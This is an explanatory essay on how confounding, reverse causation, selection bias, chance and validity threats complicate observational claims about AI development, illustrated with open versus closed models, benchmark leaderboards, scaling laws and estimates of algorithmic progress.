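# Confounding and reverse causation in observational claims about AI development

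## How a real correlation can mislead about its cause

Much of what people believe about AI development comes from comparing existing models and companies. This evidence is observational, meaning that someone recorded what developers did without assigning them to do it. For example, open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, trail closed models, which users can reach only through the owner's service. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reported in May 2026 that the best open-weight models had lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. But this lag could be real even if publishing weights does not hold a developer back.

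A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a score, and a leaderboard is a public ranking of models by such scores. Epoch's four-month figure comes from an index that combines many benchmarks into one number. The frontier means the most capable models available at a given date. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, which reaches 10^24 or more for recent large models.

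The rows of the data can be models, companies or years. A claim about open weights usually compares models, a claim about safety grades compares companies, and a claim that harms rise with capability compares years. The choice matters because there are hundreds of models but only a few leading companies, and even fewer years. Even when the rows are models, their number somewhat overstates the evidence. Epoch's table has several rows for OpenAI's GPT-5.2, one for each reasoning-time setting, all with the same index score, and different models from one company share its staff, data and budget. Whatever the rows represent, a causal question has a treatment, whose effect someone wants to know, and an outcome, which the treatment may affect. In the claim about open weights, the treatment is openness and the outcome is capability, with the index score as a proxy.

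### Six ways to get the same gap

Openness and low scores could correlate because of a direct effect, reverse causation, a confounder, selection bias, a link built into the measure, or chance. This list extends a principle from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who argued in 1956 that when two things correlate, either one causes the other or they share a cause. Leeb, Jin and Schölkopf (2025) apply that principle to AI testing in *Causality can systematically address the monsters under the bench(marks)*. In their textbook *Causal Inference*, Hernán and Robins (2024) add that two things can also correlate when they share an effect and the analyst looks only at cases with a certain value of that effect. They treat chance separately.

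A direct effect is the reading most people have in mind:

openness → score

A developer that gives its weights away has less to sell, and so perhaps less money for the next training run. Releasing the weights could also lead to a better model, if outside researchers work on it for free.

In reverse causation the supposed effect is in fact the cause:

score → openness

A company trains a model, tests it, and keeps it closed if it is good enough to charge for. OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b on 5 August 2025 and released GPT-5, a closed model, two days later. On Epoch's index, the open model scores about 141 and the closed one 150. Publishing the weights is unlikely to have lowered gpt-oss-120b's score, since its training was over by then. A commitment to openness can lower a model's capability only if it comes before training and changes what the developer can afford or chooses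 to do. Hernán and Robins point out that knowing the order of events rules out one direction of causation but does not rule out a shared cause or selection. Openness and capability can also affect each other, which economists call simultaneity.

The same pair of OpenAI models fits a third explanation equally well. A confounder is a common cause of treatment and outcome, which makes them correlate without either causing the other:

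openness ← computing budget → score

Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took 6.6 × 10^25 operations to train, about thirteen times the 4.9 × 10^24 for gpt-oss-120b, although it marks the GPT-5 figure as speculative. A company may well give away models that were cheap to make and charge for the expensive ones. The contrast is not limited to OpenAI. Epoch's estimates for eight open-weight models released between May 2025 and January 2026, by five developers in China and the United States, all lie between 4.0 and 5.8 × 10^24. Its estimates for the closed models Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Qwen3-Max, GPT-5 and Grok 4, all from 2025, run from 1.5 × 10^25 to 5 × 10^26. A difference that large could produce a gap in scores even if openness had no effect.

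Compute is at least something an outsider can estimate. Other confounders leave no trace in the data. Users of a service with several models pick among them for reasons of their own, and if they send their hardest questions to the strongest model, its average rating in the service's logs will suffer. *The Partial Testimony of Logs* (2026), a paper on judging models from such records, contains a graph of this situation, in which a hidden state influences both the choice of model and the outcome:

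choice of model ← hidden state → outcome

Assigning models to users at random removes the left-hand arrow. The logs alone offer no way to do so.

Selection bias is a false or distorted correlation that arises from which cases enter the data:

openness → entry into the data ← score

A dataset might take in every open model that someone uploads, however weak, while companies with closed models show only their successes. Closed models would then look better on average even if the full populations were alike. (Epoch's four-month figure compares only the best models of each kind, which makes it less exposed to this version of the problem.)

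A link can also sit inside the measure itself:

openness → recorded score ← capability

Chatbot Arena is a leaderboard on which members of the public type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) analysed records of about two million of these contests. Closed models received 61.4% of the data, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The organisers also retired open models more often. Developers can train on the data they collect, and when Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%, its win rate on a related test set rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. So a closed model may climb the ranking partly because the Arena gives its developer more data to train on, without a matching gain in general ability. Several members of the team work at Cohere,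 which had entered its own open-weight models and suspected unequal treatment, so their interpretation calls for some care, though their counts are less of a concern.

The last possibility is chance, for which the diagram has no arrow:

openness    score

A benchmark score is an average over a limited set of tasks, so a different set would have given a slightly different score. The model that tops a ranking has therefore probably benefited from luck as well as ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, measured this luck on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks. They drew thousands of smaller random samples of the tasks and ranked 173 models on each. They recorded how far each sample's winner scored above its own average on the full set, and scaled that excess to the full number of tasks. By this estimate, the scores of the two leaders, tied at 79.2%,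 were about 0.9 points too high. The benchmark's top score had risen thirteen times during 2025, seven of them by less than 0.9 points.

This overstatement shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of tasks, so four times as many tasks would halve it. Chance is the only rival explanation that more data of the same kind can address. Adding models with the same confounder would make the estimate more precise but leave it biased.

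### Calendar time

One confounder touches nearly every series in the field. Benchmark scores rise from year to year, and so do training compute, spending, the number of users and the number of reported incidents. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), the capital spending of the largest cloud companies has quadrupled since the release of GPT-4 in March 2023. Over about the same period Epoch's index went from 126 for GPT-4 to 159 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The two series are bound to correlate strongly, and so would almost any other pair. If two quantities each rise in a straight line, their correlation is exactly 1, whatever they measure:

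spending ← calendar time → score

A model's release date can be a confounder because it stands in for everything that changed over the same period, including chips, training methods, data and public attention. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk and colleagues, 2026) uses date as its main example of a confounder. Newer families of models need much less compute to reach a given benchmark score. They have new architectures, or network designs, but over the same years developers also increasingly tuned their training data to the kind of task that benchmarks contain. Because the architecture and the data changed together, a plain comparison of old and new models cannot separate their contributions.

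Ignoring release dates can also hide or reverse a difference between open and closed models. Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scores 148 on Epoch's index, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a closed model from February 2025, scores 142. A dataset with many recent open models and many older closed ones could show open models ahead. Epoch states the gap as months behind the frontier, which is a sensible guard against this.

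Comparing only models from the same year removes the date but not the differences among developers within that year. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, argues that these differences matter, because laboratories decide how much compute to spend after seeing, in smaller experiments, how good their algorithms are. Algorithm quality, which outsiders cannot observe, then affects both compute and performance:

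compute ← algorithm quality → performance

The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. Firms with excellent algorithms may also have the largest datasets and training runs. Or they may already be ahead and see no need to scale up, in which case good algorithms would be associated with less compute. Whitfill calls the problem selection bias in the paper's title, as economists often do. Hernán and Robins, whose usage König and colleagues follow, would call it confounding and use "selection bias" for a different problem.

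### Selection among released models

An invented example shows this fault. Suppose developers build 100 models. Each is strong or weak, and cheap or expensive to use, with 25 models in each combination. Price and strength are unrelated, since half of the cheap models and half of the expensive ones are strong. Nobody would pay a high price for a weak model, so developers never release the 25 weak, expensive models.

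| Invented example | Cheap | Expensive |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 25, released | 25, released |
| Weak | 25, released | 25, never released |
| Share strong, all models | 50% | 50% |
| Share strong, released models | 50% | 100% |

An outsider sees 75 models. Among them 50% of the cheap ones and 100% of the expensive ones are strong, and the correlation between price and strength is 0.5. An analyst could conclude that a higher price pays for better models, or that strength lets companies charge more. In the population of models that developers built, neither is true:

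price → release ← strength

Release is a common effect of price and strength. Statisticians call this a collider because two arrows meet at it in a causal diagram. If a released model is expensive, we can infer that it is strong, since the company would otherwise have held it back. The distortion appears even if companies sometimes break this rule. If they released five of the 25 weak, expensive models, 25 of the 30 expensive models on the market (83%) would be strong. Hernán and Robins give a medical example in which a gene variant and smoking each cause heart disease but are unrelated to each other. Among heart patients, people without the variant are more likely to smoke than people with it, because their disease must have had another cause.

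The usual advice to control for as much as possible is risky. Comparing models with equal compute removes a confounder, but comparing only models that reached a leaderboard's top ten may create a correlation, because the factors under study affect which models reach the top ten.

Something similar to the invented case has happened on Chatbot Arena. Singh and colleagues found that the organisers let a few companies test many versions of a model in private and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4. König and colleagues treat the decision to publish as a collider, a variable affected by both a developer's choices and its scores. A high published score is more likely to come from a company that had many attempts, which makes its training methods look better than they are. The bias does not always favour closed models, since Llama 4 is open-weight. In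 other data, the missing scores belong to closed models. Epoch's table, for example, lists an unreleased Google DeepMind system, the AI co-mathematician, without an index score.

### Potential outcomes and exchangeability

All of these explanations compete with a causal effect, which has an exact definition. Each unit has two potential outcomes: the one it would have under the treatment and the one it would have without it. The effect is the difference between them:

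effect = y(treated) − y(untreated)

König and colleagues apply the same idea to a model's training recipe, meaning all the choices that go into training it. They compare the average outcome with one change to the recipe, y(a), against the average outcome without the change, y(∅). They use averages because training is partly random, so the same recipe would not produce quite the same model twice.

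Suppose the treatment is a commitment, made before training starts, to publish a model's weights. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K2.5, so y(treated) is its recorded score, 148. The other term is the score of the model Moonshot would have built if it had planned to keep the weights private, including any effect of that plan on its income, data and outside help. Nobody can observe that score. The online text *Introduction to causal inference* uses the usual name for this obstacle, the fundamental problem of causal inference, and refers to a 1986 paper by Holland. Researchers can get around it with a small model by training many copies with the treatment and many without, but a frontier training run costs too much to repeat.

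Even the definition depends on two assumptions that are doubtful for AI companies. The first is that the treatment has a single version, but Epoch's table separates open weights with unrestricted use from open weights with restricted use, and the two might affect a developer differently. The second is that one unit's treatment does not affect another unit's outcome, but when one company publishes its weights, its competitors can build on them.

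Because researchers cannot measure individual effects, they usually estimate averages, which can hide large differences between individuals. Hernán and Robins imagine twenty Greek gods who may each receive a heart transplant. Ten would die if all of them received it, and ten would die if none did, so the average effect is zero. Yet the transplant would save six of the gods and kill six others.

To estimate even an average effect by comparing groups, an analyst needs exchangeability: treated and untreated cases would have had the same outcomes on average under the same treatment. Write y(1) for a model's score if open, y(0) for its score if closed, and E for an average over the group named after the bar. The observed gap then splits into two parts:

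$$E[y(1)\mid \text{open}] - E[y(0)\mid \text{closed}] = \big(E[y(1)\mid \text{open}] - E[y(0)\mid \text{open}]\big) + \big(E[y(0)\mid \text{open}] - E[y(0)\mid \text{closed}]\big)$$

The first bracket on the right is the effect of openness on the open models. The second is the gap that would have existed if every model had been closed, which is zero under exchangeability. Both brackets contain E[y(0) | open], the average score that the open models would have had if closed, which nobody observes.

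Suppose open models average 40 points and closed models average 50. The effect of openness depends on what the open models would have averaged had they been closed. If the answer is 50, openness lowered their average by ten points. If it is 40, openness had no effect, and if it is 35, openness raised their average by five points. All three possibilities fit every score in the dataset, and collecting more scores of the same kind would not show which is correct.

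Random assignment solves the problem because a coin toss has no connection with how strong a model was going to be. Without it, analysts compare cases that are alike in what they can measure, such as open and closed models from the same year with equal compute, and assume exchangeability within each group. This assumption is more believable than exchangeability across all cases, but no easier to test. In Hernán and Robins's transplant example, the investigators know that doctors give hearts mainly to patients in critical condition and can adjust for that, but they do not know that the doctors also prefer non-smokers. Recording smoking would let them adjust for that too, but not for anything else they had not thought to record. For AI models, as König and colleagues put it, only experiments or prior knowledge of how the data came about can help judge whether exchangeability holds, and developers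 keep much of that knowledge private.

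## Three views of what existing models can tell us

Because outsiders can rarely judge exchangeability, researchers disagree about what public data on models are good for. Some value the data for predicting how other models will perform. Others think the data can also support causal claims if the analyst states the causal assumptions and adjusts for the confounders they imply. A third group thinks that only changing the treatment settles a causal question, so experiments, even small ones, should come first. Most researchers hold more than one of these views, and some of the papers below support two.

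### Data that predict

A scaling law is a formula that predicts a model's performance from its size, its data or its training compute. To fit one, researchers normally train a family of models that share a recipe and differ mainly in size. Few can afford this, and public families tend to contain only three to five sizes. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024) built their scaling law from models that others had already trained. They could not just plot scores against compute, because some families perform far better than others with the same compute. They hypothesized that performance in every family depends on the same few capabilities, and that families differ only in how efficiently they turn compute into those capabilities.

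They began with a table of scores for 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming and other skills. They then compressed the table with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores on which the models differ most, then another sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and so on. The first component was roughly an average of all the benchmarks and accounted for nearly 80% of the variation. The top three accounted for about 97%, so three numbers per model could replace eight with little loss. Within each family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of training compute.

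The next step links the components to some other task, such as unscrambling words:

$$\text{accuracy} = \sigma(\beta_1 S_1 + \beta_2 S_2 + \beta_3 S_3 + \alpha)$$

S₁, S₂ and S₃ are a model's values on the three components. The sigmoid σ is an S-shaped curve that starts near 0, climbs steeply in the middle and levels off near 1. In most tests, Ruan and colleagues estimated the weights β and the constant α from 47 weaker models that had used no more compute than Meta's Llama 2 7B, then checked the result on 30 stronger ones. To make the scale readable, they converted each model's capability into the compute that the Llama 2 family would need to match it. On their curve for unscrambling words, a model rated at 8.4 × 10^22 operations on this scale gets about 9% right, and one rated ten times higher gets about 44%.

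Other researchers had called this task and several like it "emergent" because models seemed to jump from guessing to competence at a certain size. When dozens of models were plotted, the jumps looked like steep but smooth curves, and results from weak models were often enough to predict where stronger ones would start improving sharply. Training compute alone predicted this much less well. The same method, fitted to weaker models, also closely predicted GPT-4's scores on two benchmarks for agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps.

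A formula can fit old data because its makers kept adjusting it until it did. To guard against this, Ruan and colleagues published their fitted formulas in May 2024 and promised to test them on models that did not yet exist. By September they had 20 new models to test, including the much larger Llama 3.1 405B. The formulas did well on the emergent tasks. On school mathematics problems, they gave reasonable forecasts for models that wrote out their reasoning. Their forecasts for models that answered directly were "a bit off", but still closer than forecasts based on compute.

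This was a real test, but it showed only that skills were correlated in the new models much as they had been in the old ones. The formulas use a model's scores on standard benchmarks to predict its score on another task. Somebody must build and test the model first, so nobody could have used the formulas in May 2024 to predict how good Llama 3.1 would be.

In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) predicted a chatbot rating from the release date and a benchmark score from the rating. They forecast that, at the start of 2026, the best agents would solve 87% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and warned that this might be too low. The forecast was somewhat too high judging by the ranking that Xu and colleagues studied, where the leaders scored 79.2%. Release date is a confounder in causal comparisons, but it does no harm in a forecast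 as long as it stays correlated with the causes of progress.

The largest recent test of how high a model can score for a given amount of compute is *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026). Zhang, Jin and colleagues used thousands of open-weight models to estimate the score that only the top 2% exceed at each level of compute. They fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next, usually three months later. On four of six benchmarks, the share of new models under the curve stayed within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On hard mathematics, newer models kept scoring above the curve. A related estimate of the best score to expect from a 13-billion-parameter model on that benchmark rose from 3% to 94% between the earliest and latest models in the data.

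Averaged over all six benchmarks, the curve missed its target share by 2.2 points, while a flat line that ignored compute missed by 3.6, so some of the stability has little to do with compute. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that compute is the only driver, and they expect a new kind of training recipe could raise the whole curve. The predictive view also does not depend on sigmoids. In *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026), a neural network trained on public models predicted accuracy on 66 tasks with an average error of 1.99%, against 3.56% for the usual S-shaped formula. It also worked on model families that were not in its training data.

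A model can predict scores well without identifying what causes them. Ruan and colleagues write that their fit identifies programming ability as "driving" the performance of agents, a causal claim that their tests did not cover. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the main component in such analyses is largely a stand-in for model size. In a typical fit to 19 reasoning tasks, size accounted for about half of the component's variation. Ruan and colleagues might reply that a measure of capability ought to rise with scale. Kearns built an alternative in which size affects several capabilities, and these affect the scores with some measurement error. When Kearns held out each task in turn, the alternative had an average squared error of 1.16 on the strongest models, against 1.47 for the original method. A difference that large could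 easily arise by chance, so predictive accuracy could not decide between the two methods' different explanations of the scores.

### Causal assumptions on paper

Leeb and colleagues observe that researchers make causal assumptions anyway, usually without stating them. Some avoid causal language because it gives reviewers more to challenge. A causal diagram exposes the assumptions to criticism and shows which analysis would answer the question. They think an incomplete diagram can still be useful, as long as it does not conflict with the data and researchers revise it as they learn more.

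One of their examples is an earlier finding that language models do better at arithmetic with numbers that appear often in their training data. The original study established only a correlation, as its authors acknowledged. The obvious diagram has an arrow from frequency to accuracy, while a more cautious one gives them an unknown common cause. Drawing both makes clear that nobody had yet changed a number's frequency to see whether accuracy changed.

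Leeb and colleagues write about tests of reasoning in language models, and they want better experiments as well as better analysis. They think most of their argument applies across empirical machine learning, but using it to compare companies extends their case. To see what it could contribute to such comparisons, suppose an analyst has 80 models, each built on either a small or a large budget.

| Invented example | Open models | Closed models |
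|---|---|---|
| Small budget | 30 models, average score 40 | 10 models, average score 40 |
| Large budget | 10 models, average score 60 | 30 models, average score 60 |
| All | average score 45 | average score 55 |

To adjust for budget, the analyst compares open with closed models at each budget and weights the two differences by the share of models at that budget:

$$\text{adjusted effect} = \tfrac{1}{2}(40-40) + \tfrac{1}{2}(60-60) = 0$$

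If companies choose to open the models that were cheap to build, budget is a confounder, and zero is the right answer. But perhaps a commitment to openness cuts a company's income and so its budget. Budget is then a mediator, a step on the path from treatment to outcome:

openness → budget → score

In that case openness does cause a ten-point loss, and adjusting for budget hides it. The table fits both diagrams equally well. Leeb and colleagues concede that data often can't determine which diagram is right, so the analyst has to defend the choice with outside knowledge, such as when the company made its decision.

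Adjustment also requires both open and closed models at every level of the confounder, which König and colleagues call conditional positivity. The twelve models whose compute estimates appeared earlier don't meet this condition. All eight open models used less compute than any of the four closed ones, so no open model can be compared with a closed one at equal compute. Developers also often don't disclose a model's size or the make-up of its training data. König and colleagues suspect that this is partly why AI researchers have made so little use of causal adjustment.

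### Changing the treatment

Suppose a researcher trains two small models that differ only in how much mathematics their training data contain. Everything else that affects scores is the same for both, so the researcher does not need to list it. This protects against confounders that nobody has thought of, which no statistical adjustment can do. Repeating the runs averages out the randomness of training.

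Small experiments can also be informative about large models. König and colleagues point to DeepSeek, a Chinese developer that accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They come closest to the view that experiments must settle the matter. They judge every other method against an ideal experiment with many full-size training runs, which nobody can afford at the frontier. But they do not think a small experiment is automatically better than a good observational study.

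### Four kinds of validity

König and colleagues compare the options using a scheme, adapted from the social sciences, that separates four ways a conclusion can fail. It applies, for example, to the claim that adding mathematical text to the training data improves reasoning.

Statistical validity concerns whether the estimate is reliable given the limited number of models or runs. Internal validity concerns whether the association reflects a causal effect, which it would not if the developers who added mathematical text had also spent more on training. External validity concerns whether the effect carries over to the recipe of interest, for example from a model with one billion parameters to one with 90 billion. Construct validity requires that the treatment and outcome in the study match those in the question. For example, fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on a finished model,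 may have a different effect from including the same text from the start.

In symbols, the four conditions are:

$$\hat\beta \approx \beta \qquad \beta = \tau \qquad \tau(a,y;\psi') = \tau(a,y;\psi) \qquad \tau(a',y;\psi) = \tau(a,y;\psi)$$

Here β̂ is the estimate, β is the association we would find with unlimited data, and τ is the effect of treatment a on outcome y under training recipe ψ. A prime marks a substitute, such as a smaller model or a cheaper treatment. A condition like the last one applies to substitute outcomes.

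König and colleagues apply the scheme to small-scale proxies, observational studies and designs that use a single training run. They assess the problems that each shortcut adds to those of the ideal experiment.

| Strategy | Main threat | Further risks | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small models in place of large ones | External: the effect may change with scale or recipe | Too few runs | Internal validity |
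| Cheaper treatment or outcome | Construct: it may answer a different question | None added | Tests the full-size model |
| Observational study | Internal: confounding and selection | Few models; effects that differ between families | Evidence from full-size models |
| Single run, comparing parts of the data | Internal: the parts affect one another, and the groups may differ | Gives only average effects | Large samples |
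| Single run, with a calculated baseline | Internal: the parts affect one another | Vary with the method | Effects for individual items |

Small models have predicted some outcomes in larger models better than others. Forecasts of training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, have held up well across sizes, but forecasts of benchmark scores have a mixed record. Several teams have found that a scaling law stops working when the mix of training data changes, and a data source that looks best in small runs can lose its lead when other training settings change. More small runs would not reveal such a failure, so someone has to train a larger model to check for it.

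Treatments that take less compute can mislead even when applied to full-size models. Researchers who study whether models leak private data often fine-tune a model on the same documents several times, while ordinary training uses most documents only once. Repetition makes a model memorise more, so these studies tend to overstate the leakage. A developer that relied on them could sacrifice performance for protection it did not need.

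Observational studies avoid both problems because they use finished models of the size that matters. But to get enough models, analysts usually pool many model families. If an effect differs between families, pooling gives a more precise estimate of the average effect, but that average may not be accurate for any one developer.

A researcher can treat each document in a single training run as a separate case, and measure memorisation by comparing the model's loss on documents inside and outside the training set. But every document changes the same parameters, so training on one can affect the result for another. This interference has received much less attention than exchangeability. In a variant, researchers insert marked items at random and calculate what the result would be without training on them, although one such method lowered accuracy by up to 5%. The cases in single-run designs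 are pieces of data, so these designs cannot answer a question about companies, which needs companies as its cases.

Every strategy is vulnerable to some threat, and a study that combines two strategies has the weaknesses of both. For example, an experiment on training on the test task fine-tuned existing public models, so it measured how well they adapt to a test more directly than it measured the effects of their original training. König and colleagues recommend running separate studies with different weaknesses and checking whether they agree. Their scheme shows where each design can go wrong but does not estimate how often that happens, so it cannot be used to rank a careful observational study against a careless experiment.

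### Where the views part

Whether a forecast is enough depends on the decision. A benchmark designer who wants to know whether a test will soon be too easy needs a forecast and can mostly ignore what causes progress. A company deciding whether to publish its weights needs to know what publishing them would change. Budgeting, the use Zhang and colleagues have in mind, lies in between. A developer who uses their curve to set a budget is choosing how much compute to buy, but the curve describes developers who made that choice for their own reasons. If developers with the best data also tended to buy the most compute, a newcomer with poor data would get less from the same budget than the curve predicts.

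The sharpest disagreement is over exchangeability. König and colleagues see substantial reason to think that comparisons between existing models violate it, citing the private testing on Chatbot Arena and Whitfill's argument about how laboratories choose their compute. Leeb and colleagues would rather state a plausible simplification and improve it later. The assumption is easiest to believe within one family, where the models share a developer and most of a recipe, and the method of Ruan and colleagues gives each family its own efficiency for this reason. But comparing models within a family helps little when the treatment is a property of the company. A company's size is the same for every model in the family, and its policy on weights usually is too, so the comparison must be across companies, where exchangeability is hardest to defend.

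Opinions also differ on how much we can learn from small experiments. König and colleagues warn that no one can study an emergent ability with models too small to have it. Ruan and colleagues predicted several such abilities from weak models, but they needed some that scored at least slightly above chance. The two positions are compatible, and together they suggest that small experiments work best when the effect is already visible at small scale. A decision such as publishing weights is also hard to study this way because its effects may come through changes in a company's income, its hiring and its competitors' responses, and training two small models changes none of these.

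## Why newer models score higher for the same compute

At any given amount of training compute, newer models usually score higher than older ones. Researchers usually infer that algorithms have improved, and they measure this progress by how much the compute needed to reach a given level of performance has fallen. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. The estimated rate implies that better algorithms improved performance from 2014 to 2023 as much as 22,000 times more compute would have, although no two models in the paper's data show a reduction in compute that large.

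Analysts make this kind of estimate by working out how much of the improvement comes from the growth in compute and crediting the rest to algorithms. The rest therefore includes the effect of anything else that changed over time. For example, critics note that newer models may have had more practice for the tests. The estimate will also be wrong if the analyst misjudges the effect of compute, which critics say could happen because companies may decide how much compute to use after seeing how good their algorithms are.

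### Practice for the test

Training on the test task means training a model with knowledge of the kind of test it will take, but not on the test questions. A developer might add multiple-choice exercises to the training text, or choose the mix of data that gives the best benchmark scores. This practice is not cheating, and it has become common. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) asked how much of the newer models' lead the practice could explain.

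Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt studied base models, which have been through pretraining, the first stage of learning from text, but have not been tuned as chat assistants. The first version of the study (2024) covered 53 models and the final version covers 56, with 70 million to 70 billion parameters. The main tests were MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems. The dividing line between older and newer models was November 2023, because from about then developers' technical reports mention practices such as adding instruction data to pretraining. Moving the line by two months in either direction made little difference.

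The regression was:

$$\text{accuracy} = \alpha\,\max(0, \log C - c_e) + \theta\,\text{New} + r + \text{noise}$$

Accuracy stays at the level of guessing, r, until compute C passes a threshold c_e and then rises in proportion to the logarithm of compute. The variable "New" is 1 for models trained after November 2023 and 0 for the others, so θ is how much more accurate newer models are on average at equal compute. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimated θ, then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material and estimated it again. The material was either about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks or about 600,000 mathematics problems.

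| Gap at equal compute, in points | MMLU, before → after equal practice | GSM8K, before → after equal practice |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, first version | 6.8 → 0.5 | 16.8 → 0.1 |
| Newer and older models, final version | 7.3 → 0.5 | 19.1 → 0.5 |
| Older models, random half given practice, first version | 9.2 → 0.5 | 19.4 → 1.6 |
| Older models and copies given practice, final version | 8.6 → 0.6 | 22.3 → 0.6 |

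The gaps to the right of each arrow are small enough to be due to chance, and the table doesn't show their direction. Older models gained far more from the practice than newer ones, as we would expect if the newer ones had already practiced.

The random half is the most informative row because chance decided which older models got the practice. When all the older models then had further practice, the gap went away. The final version replaced the random split with a comparison between older models and fine-tuned copies of them, which removes all differences between the groups. Both checks show that practice can produce a lead as large as the one newer models have, but not that it did, since few developers disclose how much practice material their training data contain.

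Evaluators normally score ARC (school science) and HellaSwag (common sense) by checking which answer the model rates as the likeliest continuation, without showing it a list of options. In that format, newer and older models with equal compute did about equally well. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as lettered multiple choice, newer models led by 12.0 points on ARC and 11.4 on HellaSwag. Changing MMLU from lettered options to continuations cut the newer models' lead from 6.8 points to 0.8. Both formats require the same knowledge, so most of the lead on MMLU probably comes from skill with multiple choice. This also counts against the suspicion that newer models had simply memorised leaked questions.

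Equal practice also removed the gaps between models trained on both English and Chinese text and those trained mainly on English. Before that adjustment, the bilingual models scored 9 points higher on MMLU and 12 points higher on GSM8K at equal compute, and an analyst might have concluded that a second language makes models better at reasoning.

Practice can also change how much compute an ability seems to need. Before fine-tuning, the older models began to beat guessing on MMLU at about 1.3 × 10^22 operations. After fine-tuning on 64,000 practice questions, the threshold was 5.6 × 10^20, less than a twentieth as much.

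The adjustment removed less of the newer models' lead on harder benchmarks. Their lead fell only from 3.6 points to 2.4 on MMLU-Pro, a more difficult version of MMLU, and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest problems of the MATH benchmark. Both remaining gaps were too large to be explained by chance. The practice material may have been a poor match for MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, because most of the practice questions had four. When six wrong options were removed from each MMLU-Pro question, practice cut the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which could be due to chance. No similar test explains the remaining gap on MATH, so newer models may have become better at hard mathematics for the same compute.

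### Ability as released and ability after practice

Despite the word "confounds" in the title, the causal diagram in the paper makes practice a mediator:

release date → training on the test task → score

If the treatment is instead the architecture, as in König and colleagues' example of old and new models, practice adds to the confounding because it spread during the same years as the new architecture.

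Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues estimate the effect of a model's release date on its benchmark scores. They attribute 7.1 points on MMLU and 16.8 on GSM8K to practice, and about zero to anything else. This split assumes that the benefit of practice levels off, so that after enough further practice, a model's earlier practice no longer matters.

One reply, about construct validity, is that testing models after equal fine-tuning measures how adaptable they are rather than what they can do as released.

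Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues can fairly respond that developers rarely use a base model without adapting it first. A hospital that plans to fine-tune a model for one kind of record should care about performance after adaptation. But a person who opens a chatbot uses it as it is, and is better served by a model that can already solve equations than by one that could learn to. If a developer has found training material that teaches mathematics with little compute, it is reasonable to count that as progress too, though not as progress in architecture. The gain may not carry over to tasks unlike those in the material.

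Models with more compute still did better on MMLU after heavy fine-tuning, which counts against the harsher criticism that fine-tuning makes all models look alike and so hides real differences. The regression accounted for 94% of the variation in scores before fine-tuning and 99% after it.

The adjustment may have hidden a different improvement, though. Many newer models are smaller than older ones with the same compute and have trained on more text, because small models are cheaper to run. Llama 3 8B closely matched Llama 2 70B with similar compute. According to the scaling laws of the time, a model this small for its compute should perform somewhat worse. If newer models still match older ones, better data or design has probably made up the difference. A θ of zero is therefore compatible with some real progress.

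All the models in the study are open-weight and date from 2021 to 2024. Most frontier models are closed, so outsiders cannot repeat the adjustment where the question now matters most. Evaluators also cannot match practice material that a developer keeps private, a limit noted in the 2024 version.

### Compute chosen after the algorithms

Practice with multiple choice matters less for the estimate by Ho and colleagues, because they measured performance by loss on ordinary text. They collected results for 231 models on Wikipedia articles and on Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Their starting point was a standard scaling law:

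$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

L is the loss, N the number of parameters and D the amount of training text. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because text is never fully predictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and its dataset grow.

To this they added progress. They assumed that each parameter and each piece of text becomes more productive at a constant rate, so that the law in year Y becomes:

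$$L = E + A\,(N e^{ht})^{-\alpha} + B\,(D e^{gt})^{-\beta}$$

Here t = Y − Y₀ is the time in years since a reference year Y₀. The rate g is the yearly growth in how effective a given amount of text is, and h is the same for parameters. Their sum is the growth rate of effective compute, since training compute is roughly 6ND. The estimated halving time for the compute needed to reach a given score was 8.4 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months.

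Whitfill objects that this equation gives every developer in a given year the same algorithms, whether it is a leading company or a university department. He adds a term ε for how much better or worse a developer's algorithms are than the trend for that year. To keep the algebra short, he drops E and supposes that the model is so large that only the data limit it. Taking logarithms then gives:

$$\ln L = \ln B - \beta \ln D - \beta_{\text{year}}(Y - Y_0) - \beta\varepsilon$$

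Here β_year stands for βg. Outsiders cannot observe ε, so the analyst fits the equation without it. The error depends on three quantities. Let s be the covariance between ln D and ε, which is positive if developers with better algorithms use more data. Let c be the yearly growth of ln D, and let V be the variance left in ln D after removing that growth. With unlimited data, the estimates, marked with hats, approach:

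$$\hat\beta = \beta\left(1 + \frac{s}{V}\right) \qquad \hat\beta_{\text{year}} = \beta_{\text{year}} - \beta c\,\frac{s}{V}$$

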